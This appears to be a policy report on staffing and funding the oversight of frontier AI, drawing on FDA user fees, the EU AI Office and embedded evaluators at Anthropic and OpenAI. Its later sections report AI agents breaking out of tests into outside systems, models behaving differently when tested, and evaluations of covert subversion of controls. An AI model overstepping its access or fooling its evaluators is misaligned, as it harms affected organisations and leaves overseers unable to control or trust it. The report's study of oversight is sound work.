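For fiscal year 2026 the FDA aimed to collect $1.56 billion from brand-name drugs, 80% of it from annual programme fees. At that year's rates, this equals programme fees for about 2,800 products plus 66 full application fees. The programme fees give the agency a fairly steady income even when few companies apply. The FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* says the money goes into a common pool and is "not a fee for service", so a company does not pay for its own reviewers. The FDA can raise the total it collects if it forecasts a lasting increase in applications.

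User fees fund about half of the FDA's budget, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*. For human drugs, the share is roughly two-thirds. In fiscal year 2025, fees on brand-name drugs paid for $972 million in salaries and benefits. The 2022 renewal of the fee program provided about $111 million for 352 new posts, or $316,000 a post. At that rate, the $972 million would cover about 3,100 people, compared with the roughly 1,300 who reviewed drugs in 1992.

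Reviews also became much faster. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) reports that they took more than 29 months on average in 1992, while the median is now 12 months for a standard application and 8 for a priority one. These medians match the FDA's deadlines of ten and six months, which start after a 60-day check that the application is complete. The Chamber, a business lobby, credits the fees with the whole improvement. It compares an average with a median, and the FDA changed in other ways over 30 years, but more than doubling the staff must have helped.

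### Negotiating the next renewal

The current law expires on 30 September 2027. In August 2026 the FDA published the terms it negotiated with industry for the next five years, and it must send a final version to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

Much of the draft aims to avoid late surprises. The FDA would prioritize reviewing plans for a drug's most important trials, so that companies get answers before the trials start. It would meet companies to discuss their factories three to six months before they apply, and again after an inspection. If the inspection found problems, the FDA could extend its deadline once to consider the company's response. Outside assessors would study why so many applications fail in the first round. Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) also describes lower fees for companies that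 run trials in the United States, and a new fee for adding uses to an approved drug. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, calls the deal the first in thirty years to get "shorter, cheaper, and lighter on hiring".

Companies negotiate these terms with the FDA, which gives them some influence over their regulator. FDA's *PDUFA VIII*, a public log of the talks, lists 57 sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with patient groups and other outsiders. The industry sessions covered the FDA's finances, its meetings with companies and its monitoring of drugs already on sale. When the FDA presented the proposed agreement to consumer groups in April, the groups raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data (FDA, 2026).

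### Do deadlines make reviews worse?

Companies pay the fee whether or not the FDA approves their drug. Steven Grossman, a consultant, says in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* that the fee pays for more reviewers and timely reviews, but "does not buy yes". Rushed reviews are a more plausible danger than bought approvals.

In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than other drugs to run into serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA staff disputed the data, and Carpenter's team corrected some errors but stood by the conclusion. The study compares approvals made near a deadline with others, so it cannot show whether the whole system became less safe after 1992. GAO compared the periods before and after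 the fees began, and found that companies withdrew about 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before and about 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. Withdrawals are rare, so this small difference could be chance. The two results suggest that a fixed deadline can push reviewers to decide before they are ready, but that fees did not make the FDA careless in general.

Deadlines also draw effort towards the work they cover. The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company does further studies, and there has been less pressure to finish those on time. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments. An AI regulator with deadlines for reviewing new models but none for following them up could see similar delays in the follow-up work.

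### Devices: three levels of review

The FDA could not demand large trials for every thermometer and bandage, so it sorts medical devices by risk. The numbers below are approximate.

| Route | What the company must show | Fee, fiscal year 2027 | Devices a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | Its own evidence, usually from clinical trials, that a high-risk device is safe and effective | $636,732 | A few dozen new devices |
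| De Novo | That a new kind of device with lower risk is safe and effective | $191,020 | A few dozen |
| Clearance, known as 510(k) | That the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | $28,653 | About 3,000 |
| Exempt | Nothing before sale, though most makers must register and list the device | No application fee | No applications to count |

Small businesses pay a quarter of each of the three application fees. Because the industry has far more products than the FDA has reviewers, the agency gives its most demanding review to perhaps one in fifty of the new devices it examines, and does not examine most simple devices before sale.

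Clearance by similarity saves the most work, but it is risky because a device can be cleared for resembling an earlier one that was cleared the same way, and nobody may have tested any of them in a large trial. DePuy's ASR metal hip implant reached American patients by this route, and the company recalled it in 2010 after too many patients had needed repeat surgery.

A small amount of further training can remove an AI model's safeguards, so a fine-tuned model may do very different things for a user than the original, even when their parameters are nearly identical. Many fine-tuned models would seem suited to clearance because they differ little from a model that officials have already reviewed, but a regulator would have to compare the models' behaviour, which takes more work than comparing their descriptions.

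### Factories that nobody has visited

A drug that passed its trials can still harm people if it is made badly, so the FDA inspects factories. The number of sites causes the FDA the most trouble here, because an inspector has to travel to each one. In 2008 GAO calculated that, at its pace then, the FDA would need more than 13 years to inspect every foreign drug factory once. By 2016 the agency had improved a good deal, but it might still never have inspected about a third of foreign factories, or roughly 1,000.

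The pandemic then stopped most visits. In late 2024 GAO reported that the FDA did about a third fewer drug inspections in fiscal year 2023 than in 2019, and that around one in six investigator posts was vacant. Investigators make long trips, often to India or China, and new ones need considerable training before they can inspect a foreign factory alone.

Fees on brand-name drugs do little to solve this, because the FDA may spend them only on reviewing applications, which includes inspections before approval but not routine ones afterwards. These fees contributed $972 million to the payroll in 2025, of which the office responsible for inspections received $7.7 million, less than 1%. Fees on generic drug factories also help fund inspections. Even so, the FDA has most reliably added staff for the work that companies are waiting for.

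User fees protect a regulator from a shortage of money but not from a hiring freeze or a decision to dismiss its staff. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it said it would spare reviewers and inspectors. The FDA later estimated that its fee-funded payroll for brand-name drugs would fall by 6% in fiscal year 2026 while fee income rose by 7%. It expected to end that year with about $522 million in usable reserves, nearly 20 weeks of spending. By law it must lower its fees if reserves exceed 14 weeks, and it expected to do so for 2027. Fees for that year fell by 1.7% for applications and 5.7% for products. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) suggests that staff cuts may be the reason, but also mentions a recovery in the number of applications.

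### Would it work for AI?

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that FDA-style approval would suit frontier AI as things stood in 2024. They are also less sure of the claim, made at the start of this section, that the number of firms doesn't matter. They think there are many drug companies but not "so large" a number as to be unmanageable, and far fewer work on any one disease. They suspect that approval regulation depends partly on an industry having few firms, though they admit that nobody has proved this. Frontier AI would probably meet this condition more easily than medicines do. Their main objections concern the product and the tests.

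An approved drug is a particular molecule, and every pill should contain the same amount of it, so doctors can combine reports from thousands of patients to learn about a single product. A developer or its customers may change an AI model after approval by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Officials would have far too many applications to review if they required a new one for every change, but without any new applications, the approval would soon apply to a model that few people were using. They could require a new review only when a change affected the model's performance on dangerous tasks, but someone would have to test the model to determine whether it had.

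Drug reviewers also have an accepted kind of trial. They know many of the ways a drug can injure the liver or heart, and they can estimate how often such injuries occur by counting cases among hundreds or thousands of patients. AI testers cannot run this kind of trial for a catastrophe that has never occurred, so they use red teaming, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. This is useful, but testers find mainly what they think to look for. Carpenter and Ezell compare it with the tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model might also behave better in a test than in use.

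The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, makes a more hopeful case for borrowing from the FDA. One practice it describes, having officials approve the plan for a test before the company runs it, would transfer fairly easily. A developer that had agreed to its tests and pass marks in advance could not drop the tests its model failed. Officials would still need to work out which dangers to test for, but the results would be harder to manipulate.

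The point of sale is also a less useful checkpoint for AI. A failed drug in a storeroom harms nobody, and an unapproved one is hard to sell in secret because doctors have to prescribe it and insurers usually have to pay for it. But an AI model can do harm before its release, which is why Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring permission for development too. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that cloud providers could help detect large training runs. After release, AI has no equivalent of the doctors and pharmacists who control access to medicines.

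The AI Now Institute (2024) argues that FDA methods suit AI applications better than the general models they are built on, because officials can test whether a product is safe and effective for a stated use. A program that reads X-rays, for example, has a defined task and a known group of patients. If that is right, the FDA's experience is more relevant to the many companies that deploy AI in risky settings than to the few that develop frontier models. A regulator could sort applications by risk, as the FDA does with devices, and charge for the more demanding reviews. This would partly answer the objection that deployers go unmonitored, but it would not cover people who use a model privately or for crime.

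The conditions that AI lacks may still develop. Drug regulation took most of a century to reach its present form, and the FDA gained its strongest powers only as pharmacology and statistics improved. Carpenter and Ezell recommend starting with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and learning from them. But they acknowledge that if the first serious AI accident is bad enough, there may be little chance to learn from it.

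### What a fee could pay for

User fees would transfer to AI more easily than drug trials. Stein and Dunlop want mandatory industry fees to fund oversight, and the FDA's figures allow a rough estimate of how large they would have to be. (Developers already pay some private evaluators, which raises separate problems of independence.) If all developers paid the same amount, the yearly fee would be:

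fee per developer = p × (a + F/N)

Here p is the yearly cost of one official. As in the workload formula, a is the staff needed per developer, F is the fixed staff and N is the number of developers. Suppose that p is $316,000, the FDA's cost for a new post, that each developer needs 20 officials, as the largest banks did in New York, and that 60 people work on standards, research and test tools. The figure of 60 is a guess, and the example leaves out computing costs and any extra staff for individual models and incidents.

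| Developers | Officials | Fee per developer | Fee if each official cost twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | $12.6 million | $25.3 million |
| 5 | 160 | $10.1 million | $20.2 million |
| 30 | 660 | $7.0 million | $13.9 million |

The last column allows for the high salaries of AI specialists. With five developers, the basic fee would be 2% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. A regulator could scale the fee by company size, as the FDA does for generic drug companies, the largest of which pay ten times as much as the smallest. So developers could afford quite a large regulator, and the fee per developer would fall as more of them joined, provided the regulator could find another 20 qualified people each time.

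A regulator funded by only a few companies would also depend heavily on each one. In 2026 the annual fee for each brand-name product was about 0.03% of what the FDA aimed to collect from such drugs, so even a company with a hundred products would have supplied less than 3%. If five AI developers split the fees equally, each would supply 20% of their regulator's fee income. If one merged with a competitor or moved abroad, the regulator would have to dismiss staff or charge the remaining four more. In negotiations like the FDA's, five companies could also agree on their demands more easily than hundreds could. Congress could reduce their influence by fixing the fee formula in law, paying for part of the work from taxes, and requiring a larger reserve than the FDA's, which covers ten to fourteen weeks of operations.

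## The EU AI Office: one regulator for general-purpose models

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the first public body with binding powers specifically over general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the companies that make these models, test the models itself and fine companies that break the rules. Only about ten companies make the most advanced models, so the Office should be well placed to oversee them closely if having few developers makes that feasible. But in July 2026 only 38 of its 145 staff worked on AI safety.

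### Two tiers of duties

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates providers, meaning companies that place a model on the European market, wherever they are based. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as a rough lower limit for models that generate text, speech, images or video. This is a thousandth of the American threshold, so the lower tier includes companies far from the frontier.

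The upper tier consists of models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes this as a risk of large-scale harm, for example from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses such a risk.

| Tier | Which models | Duties that start here |
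|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | Roughly, those above 10²³ FLOP that can do many different tasks | Keep technical documentation; tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
| Systemic risk | Those above 10²⁵ FLOP, and any others the Commission designates | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model and its hardware from attack |

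Providers of open-source models can skip some of the documentation, as the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026) explains, unless the model is in the upper tier. A separate rule determines when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider must meet the upper tier's duties. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. If companies count their compute honestly, these notifications spare the Office much of the guesswork that Epoch had to do from public information.

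Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have a two-year grace period, according to *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). This covers nearly all of the 33 models on Epoch's list, but most of their makers have since released newer models that it doesn't cover.

### Which companies are covered

The Commission has not named all the companies it regards as covered. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said it had sent safety questions to about ten firms with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to the Polish news report *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* (TVN24). That is close to the twelve developers on Epoch's list, though some of those may not sell their models in Europe.

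The companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice are easier to identify. Independent experts wrote the voluntary code, published in July 2025, to explain how providers can comply with the Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed.

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and said in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The Commission warned in its guidelines that companies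 that had not signed might receive more requests for information, because officials would know less about how they work.

### How many officials for each company

The Office has grown. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff roughly half a year before the rules for models began to apply, with only about 30 working on the Act (Voss wanted more than 200). In mid-2026 Virkkunen told Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A Commission official then gave Soares slightly different figures of 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The other teams do work such as promoting research and innovation.

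Virkkunen said that about 20 companies had received questions on copyright, in addition to the ten that received questions on safety. If no company received both sets of questions, the Office was dealing with about 30 providers.

| Staff counted | People | For each of 10 advanced providers | For each of 30 providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 38 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| AI safety plus regulation and compliance | 72 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
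| Whole Office | 145 | 14.5 | 4.8 |

The first row is the fairest comparison with the New York Fed, which had about 20 officials working on each large company. Even 3.8 people per developer overstates the attention each receives, since the same unit also works on test methods and guidance for the whole industry. These tasks belong to F in the workload formula and could easily occupy half the unit, leaving about two people per developer. Beyond the frontier developers' models, the Office also supervises AI systems that a company has built on its own model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

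Other counts of the enforcement staff are lower still. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit with the new powers at 36 people, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, told Soares that about 35 people worked on enforcement. These figures seem to count only one of the two relevant teams.

The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to the safety unit, it would have 7.6 people for each advanced provider. Eight think tanks asked in an open letter for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report. That would be 16 for each of today's ten advanced providers. Voss's figure of 200 staff would mean 20 for each, the same as at the New York Fed, and would still be well under 1% of the Commission's workforce.

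The AI Office has had trouble filling its posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, describes lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, when technical staff at leading AI companies could earn more than $1 million. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff have to be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to hire from all 27 member countries. The post of lead scientific adviser was still vacant at the time, although applications had closed the previous December. By August 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. The Office did attract some well-known researchers, including one from Google, but at least two staff members left for the UK's AI Security Institute.

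That institute had about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It can pay above usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It also began with £100 million, more than double the €46.5 million that Transformer, citing a think tank, gives for the AI Office, but it had no law to enforce. The comparison suggests that a government can recruit AI specialists faster than the Commission has if it relaxes its ordinary rules on pay and nationality.

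The EU budget funds the AI Office. The EU charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee for their supervision under another law, but the AI Act as passed included no such fee. The Office therefore does not depend on the companies it oversees for money, as the FDA does, but it has to ask for new posts in each budget round.

### What the Office can do

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the Office's main powers over models as a sequence. Officials begin with a request for information that states its purpose and a deadline. If the answers are not good enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself. It can then order the provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

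Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. A provider that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation risks the same fine as one that breaks its main duties.

These powers fall some way short of supervision as Wills describes it. Mondaq mentions inspections of premises and interviews with staff only for AI systems the Office oversees, not for models. An official who wanted to know how managers had decided to release a model would mostly have to ask in writing. Most frontier developers also sell a chatbot built on their own model, so inspecting the chatbot might give officials another way to get such information.

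The EU can have trouble getting access to a model even when the law is clear. It had to wait months to test Mythos, a model Anthropic revealed earlier in 2026, because of American export control orders. An EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The German trade site etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments to test models and is in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. These environments would not help if an American order kept a model out of them.

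### What it had done by December 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq applies that figure to the copyright requests alone, but Virkkunen's numbers suggest that it covers all the requests.

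In the safety requests, the Commission asked how companies protect their models, use outside experts to test them, and monitor models already on the market. It enclosed guidance on how outside evaluation should work. The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

In October Virkkunen said publicly that the Office had begun enforcing the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, which the Office reportedly considered insufficient. Virkkunen listed the same subjects as in August,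 so she was probably describing those requests rather than new ones.

On 6 November the Office put further questions only to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese report, quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

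By early December the Commission had announced no formal investigation, compulsory evaluation, market restriction or fine under its powers over models. Four months is a short time, and Virkkunen told ECO that requests for information always come first. But a supervisory team inside either company probably wouldn't have needed to ask in November how many incidents had occurred since the summer.

Lawyers and legislators also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say this leaves Europeans unprotected. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replies that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control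 affects the EU's internal market. Until a court rules on this, a developer could challenge an order about a model it has not yet released.

Some critics doubt the Commission's willingness to use its powers more than they doubt its ability to. Most of the companies are American, and in July President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced fines of €890 million against Google under a different law. Touzet and others signed a letter urging the Commission to act early, because its first few months of enforcement could set expectations for years. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had enough information to act and still delayed. A bigger AI Office could also delay if its leaders feared Washington's response.

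### Borrowed experts

The Office makes up for some of its staff shortage with outside experts. Its Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, appointed for two years, who advise on which models pose systemic risk and how to evaluate them, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The panel can also send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model that seems to pose a systemic risk. An alert can lead the Commission to designate a model below the compute threshold or to evaluate one above it.

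The panel's sixty experts outnumber the safety unit's staff, but they have other jobs. If each worked 20 days a year for the panel, together they would do the work of five or six full-time officials. They are more useful for judgements that need rare knowledge, such as whether a test of biological dangers is sound, than for reading every provider's reports.

The Act also allows the Commission to appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help assess risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic offered access to Mythos, also helps. Contractors can build tests faster than the Office can hire people to build them, and they don't have to be EU officials on EU pay scales. But someone at the Office still has to specify the work and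 notice when the results are wrong, as the FAA's overstretched engineers had to do with Boeing's work.

### More models than officials

The Act's duties apply to each model, so much of the Office's work falls under bM, the part of the workload formula that grows with the number of models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies an average of about 37 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP a year until the end of 2028, or roughly one a year for each member of the safety unit. Some will never reach the European market. But Virkkunen says that evaluating advanced models takes great expertise and plenty of time and is becoming harder, so the staff needed per model may also rise.

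The Commission could reduce the number of models covered by raising the threshold, unless Parliament or the EU's member governments objected. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the same forecast would give about 21 new models a year. If dangerous models then fell below the new threshold, the Commission could lower it again, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow, or designate a single model below it. Officials or the panel would have to notice a model before the Commission could designate it.

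Accepting the Code of Practice as evidence of compliance saves the Office more work. Signatories to its safety chapter write a safety framework for the company and a report on each model, and send both to the Office. Officials can check these similar documents against a common list of commitments instead of working out from scratch what each company ought to do. They still have to verify that the documents are accurate. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Code before their agents broke into other organisations' systems.

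The Office is already choosing priorities. It did not question every provider in August, because it had been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Touzet thinks it should go further and focus its small staff on the few companies with the most capable models. She would start with cyber risks but would not ignore biological risks just because no incident has drawn attention to them.

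Concentrating on the ten leading developers is probably the best use of the Office's 38 safety staff. To learn about the others, the Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build on another provider's model. It would probably learn of a dangerous model from outside the leading ten through one of these channels or an alert from the scientific panel, though it might not learn of it at all.

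## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI invited private organisations to do some of the close monitoring that the EU AI Office lacks the staff for. Outside evaluators test a developer's models or audit its safety practices. They often had only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release, according to Dave Kasten of the evaluator Palisade Research in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Embedded evaluators work inside the company, ideally with much the same access as an employee. By December, a team of six was working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations, one of which was to send another six people.

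### The promises of September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September to embed outside evaluators in the company, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that he wanted AI companies to slow down and that embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to match the promise and give evaluators "employee-like access".

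On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. They promised, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and CNBC (2026) noted that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or who they would report to. A company could probably keep this promise by having an auditing firm visit for a few weeks each year, which is much less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

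Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to work inside AI companies. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, before release. For example, a model with unintended aims might try to corrupt its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model is running, and testing the model can't reveal these. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do more embedded work. But its main example is a good one. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

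### What access the evaluators received

On 18 September, Anthropic announced its first partner, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or, in general, model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require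 redactions in narrowly defined categories.

Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights than METR, which is in the top tier, the only one with employee-like access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report.

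OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The four organisations have quite different tasks and terms:

| Evaluator | People or time | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI approves the team; no public results on internal-only models |
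| METR | Two assessments | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; how well OpenAI's monitoring works | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | Embedded researchers | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's task resembles the review of a safety case. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will examine whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have done so during internal use, and whether their written reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI will provide code, training data and records of how it rewarded the models, and will let Apollo question partly trained versions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information for technical,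 security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

The rules for talking to employees are stricter. If someone OpenAI has not approved contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Boeing placed similar restrictions on the engineers who acted for the FAA.

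In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which are one of the easiest ways to learn what worries the staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

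Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the nonprofit's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge. He is right on the published terms, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR's team at Anthropic comes closer to supervision as Wills describes it, because the team can see much more of the company. But it cannot order Anthropic to change anything or delay a launch.

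### What METR could say in public

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. This is the best evidence so far that an evaluator working with a developer's private information can publicly disagree with the developer.

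METR's reasoning is harder to check in the other report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and readers have to trust METR's judgement.

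### How many developers the evaluators could cover

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The figures are not quite comparable, because supporters may pay their commitments over several years. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on tasks from particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in new funding.

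Funding therefore seems to be growing faster than staff. If an evaluator costs $632,000 a year, twice the FDA's cost for a new post, METR's $71 million would pay for about 112 evaluators for a year, more than double its present workforce. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest an average of at least $400 million a year, enough for about 630 people at the same cost. But they only expect to invest this much and have not budgeted it, and some of it will presumably pay for computing.

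An evaluation organisation cannot place all its staff inside developers, because it needs some of them to run the organisation and design new tests. The table's figure for METR is about 24 people, on the assumption that it could embed half of its staff. The larger workforces are guesses at how many people all the specialist evaluators could supply together, now and after doubling their staff.

| People available to embed | Developers covered by teams of six | Developers covered by teams of 20 |
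|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 | 1 |
| 75 | 12 | 3 |
| 150 | 25 | 7 |

The existing evaluators could perhaps put small teams into all ten or so developers that the EU considers most advanced, but they could not match the New York Fed, which had 20 officials per company for the largest banks. With thirty developers, even teams of six would require 180 evaluators.

Six may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that people with the same access as employees also get as many documents as employees do. He says a small team that also designs its own tests will spend most of its time keeping up and will leave some documents unread. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell notes that those examiners work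 in larger teams.

Evaluators also find it hard to share what they learn. Clubic reports that METR's embedded team is not allowed to discuss its work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because METR's staff may also work for other companies. If evaluators must keep each developer's secrets separate, they can make few of the comparisons between companies that bank supervisors rely on.

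Some limits on outside evaluation don't depend on the number of evaluators. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio received four and had to reduce the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers have all the bargaining power and that only a legal requirement would change this.

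### Who pays, who chooses and who sees the findings

METR takes no payment from AI companies. Its money comes from individuals, charitable foundations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But METR has disclosed that free computing and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Transluce is also working unpaid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

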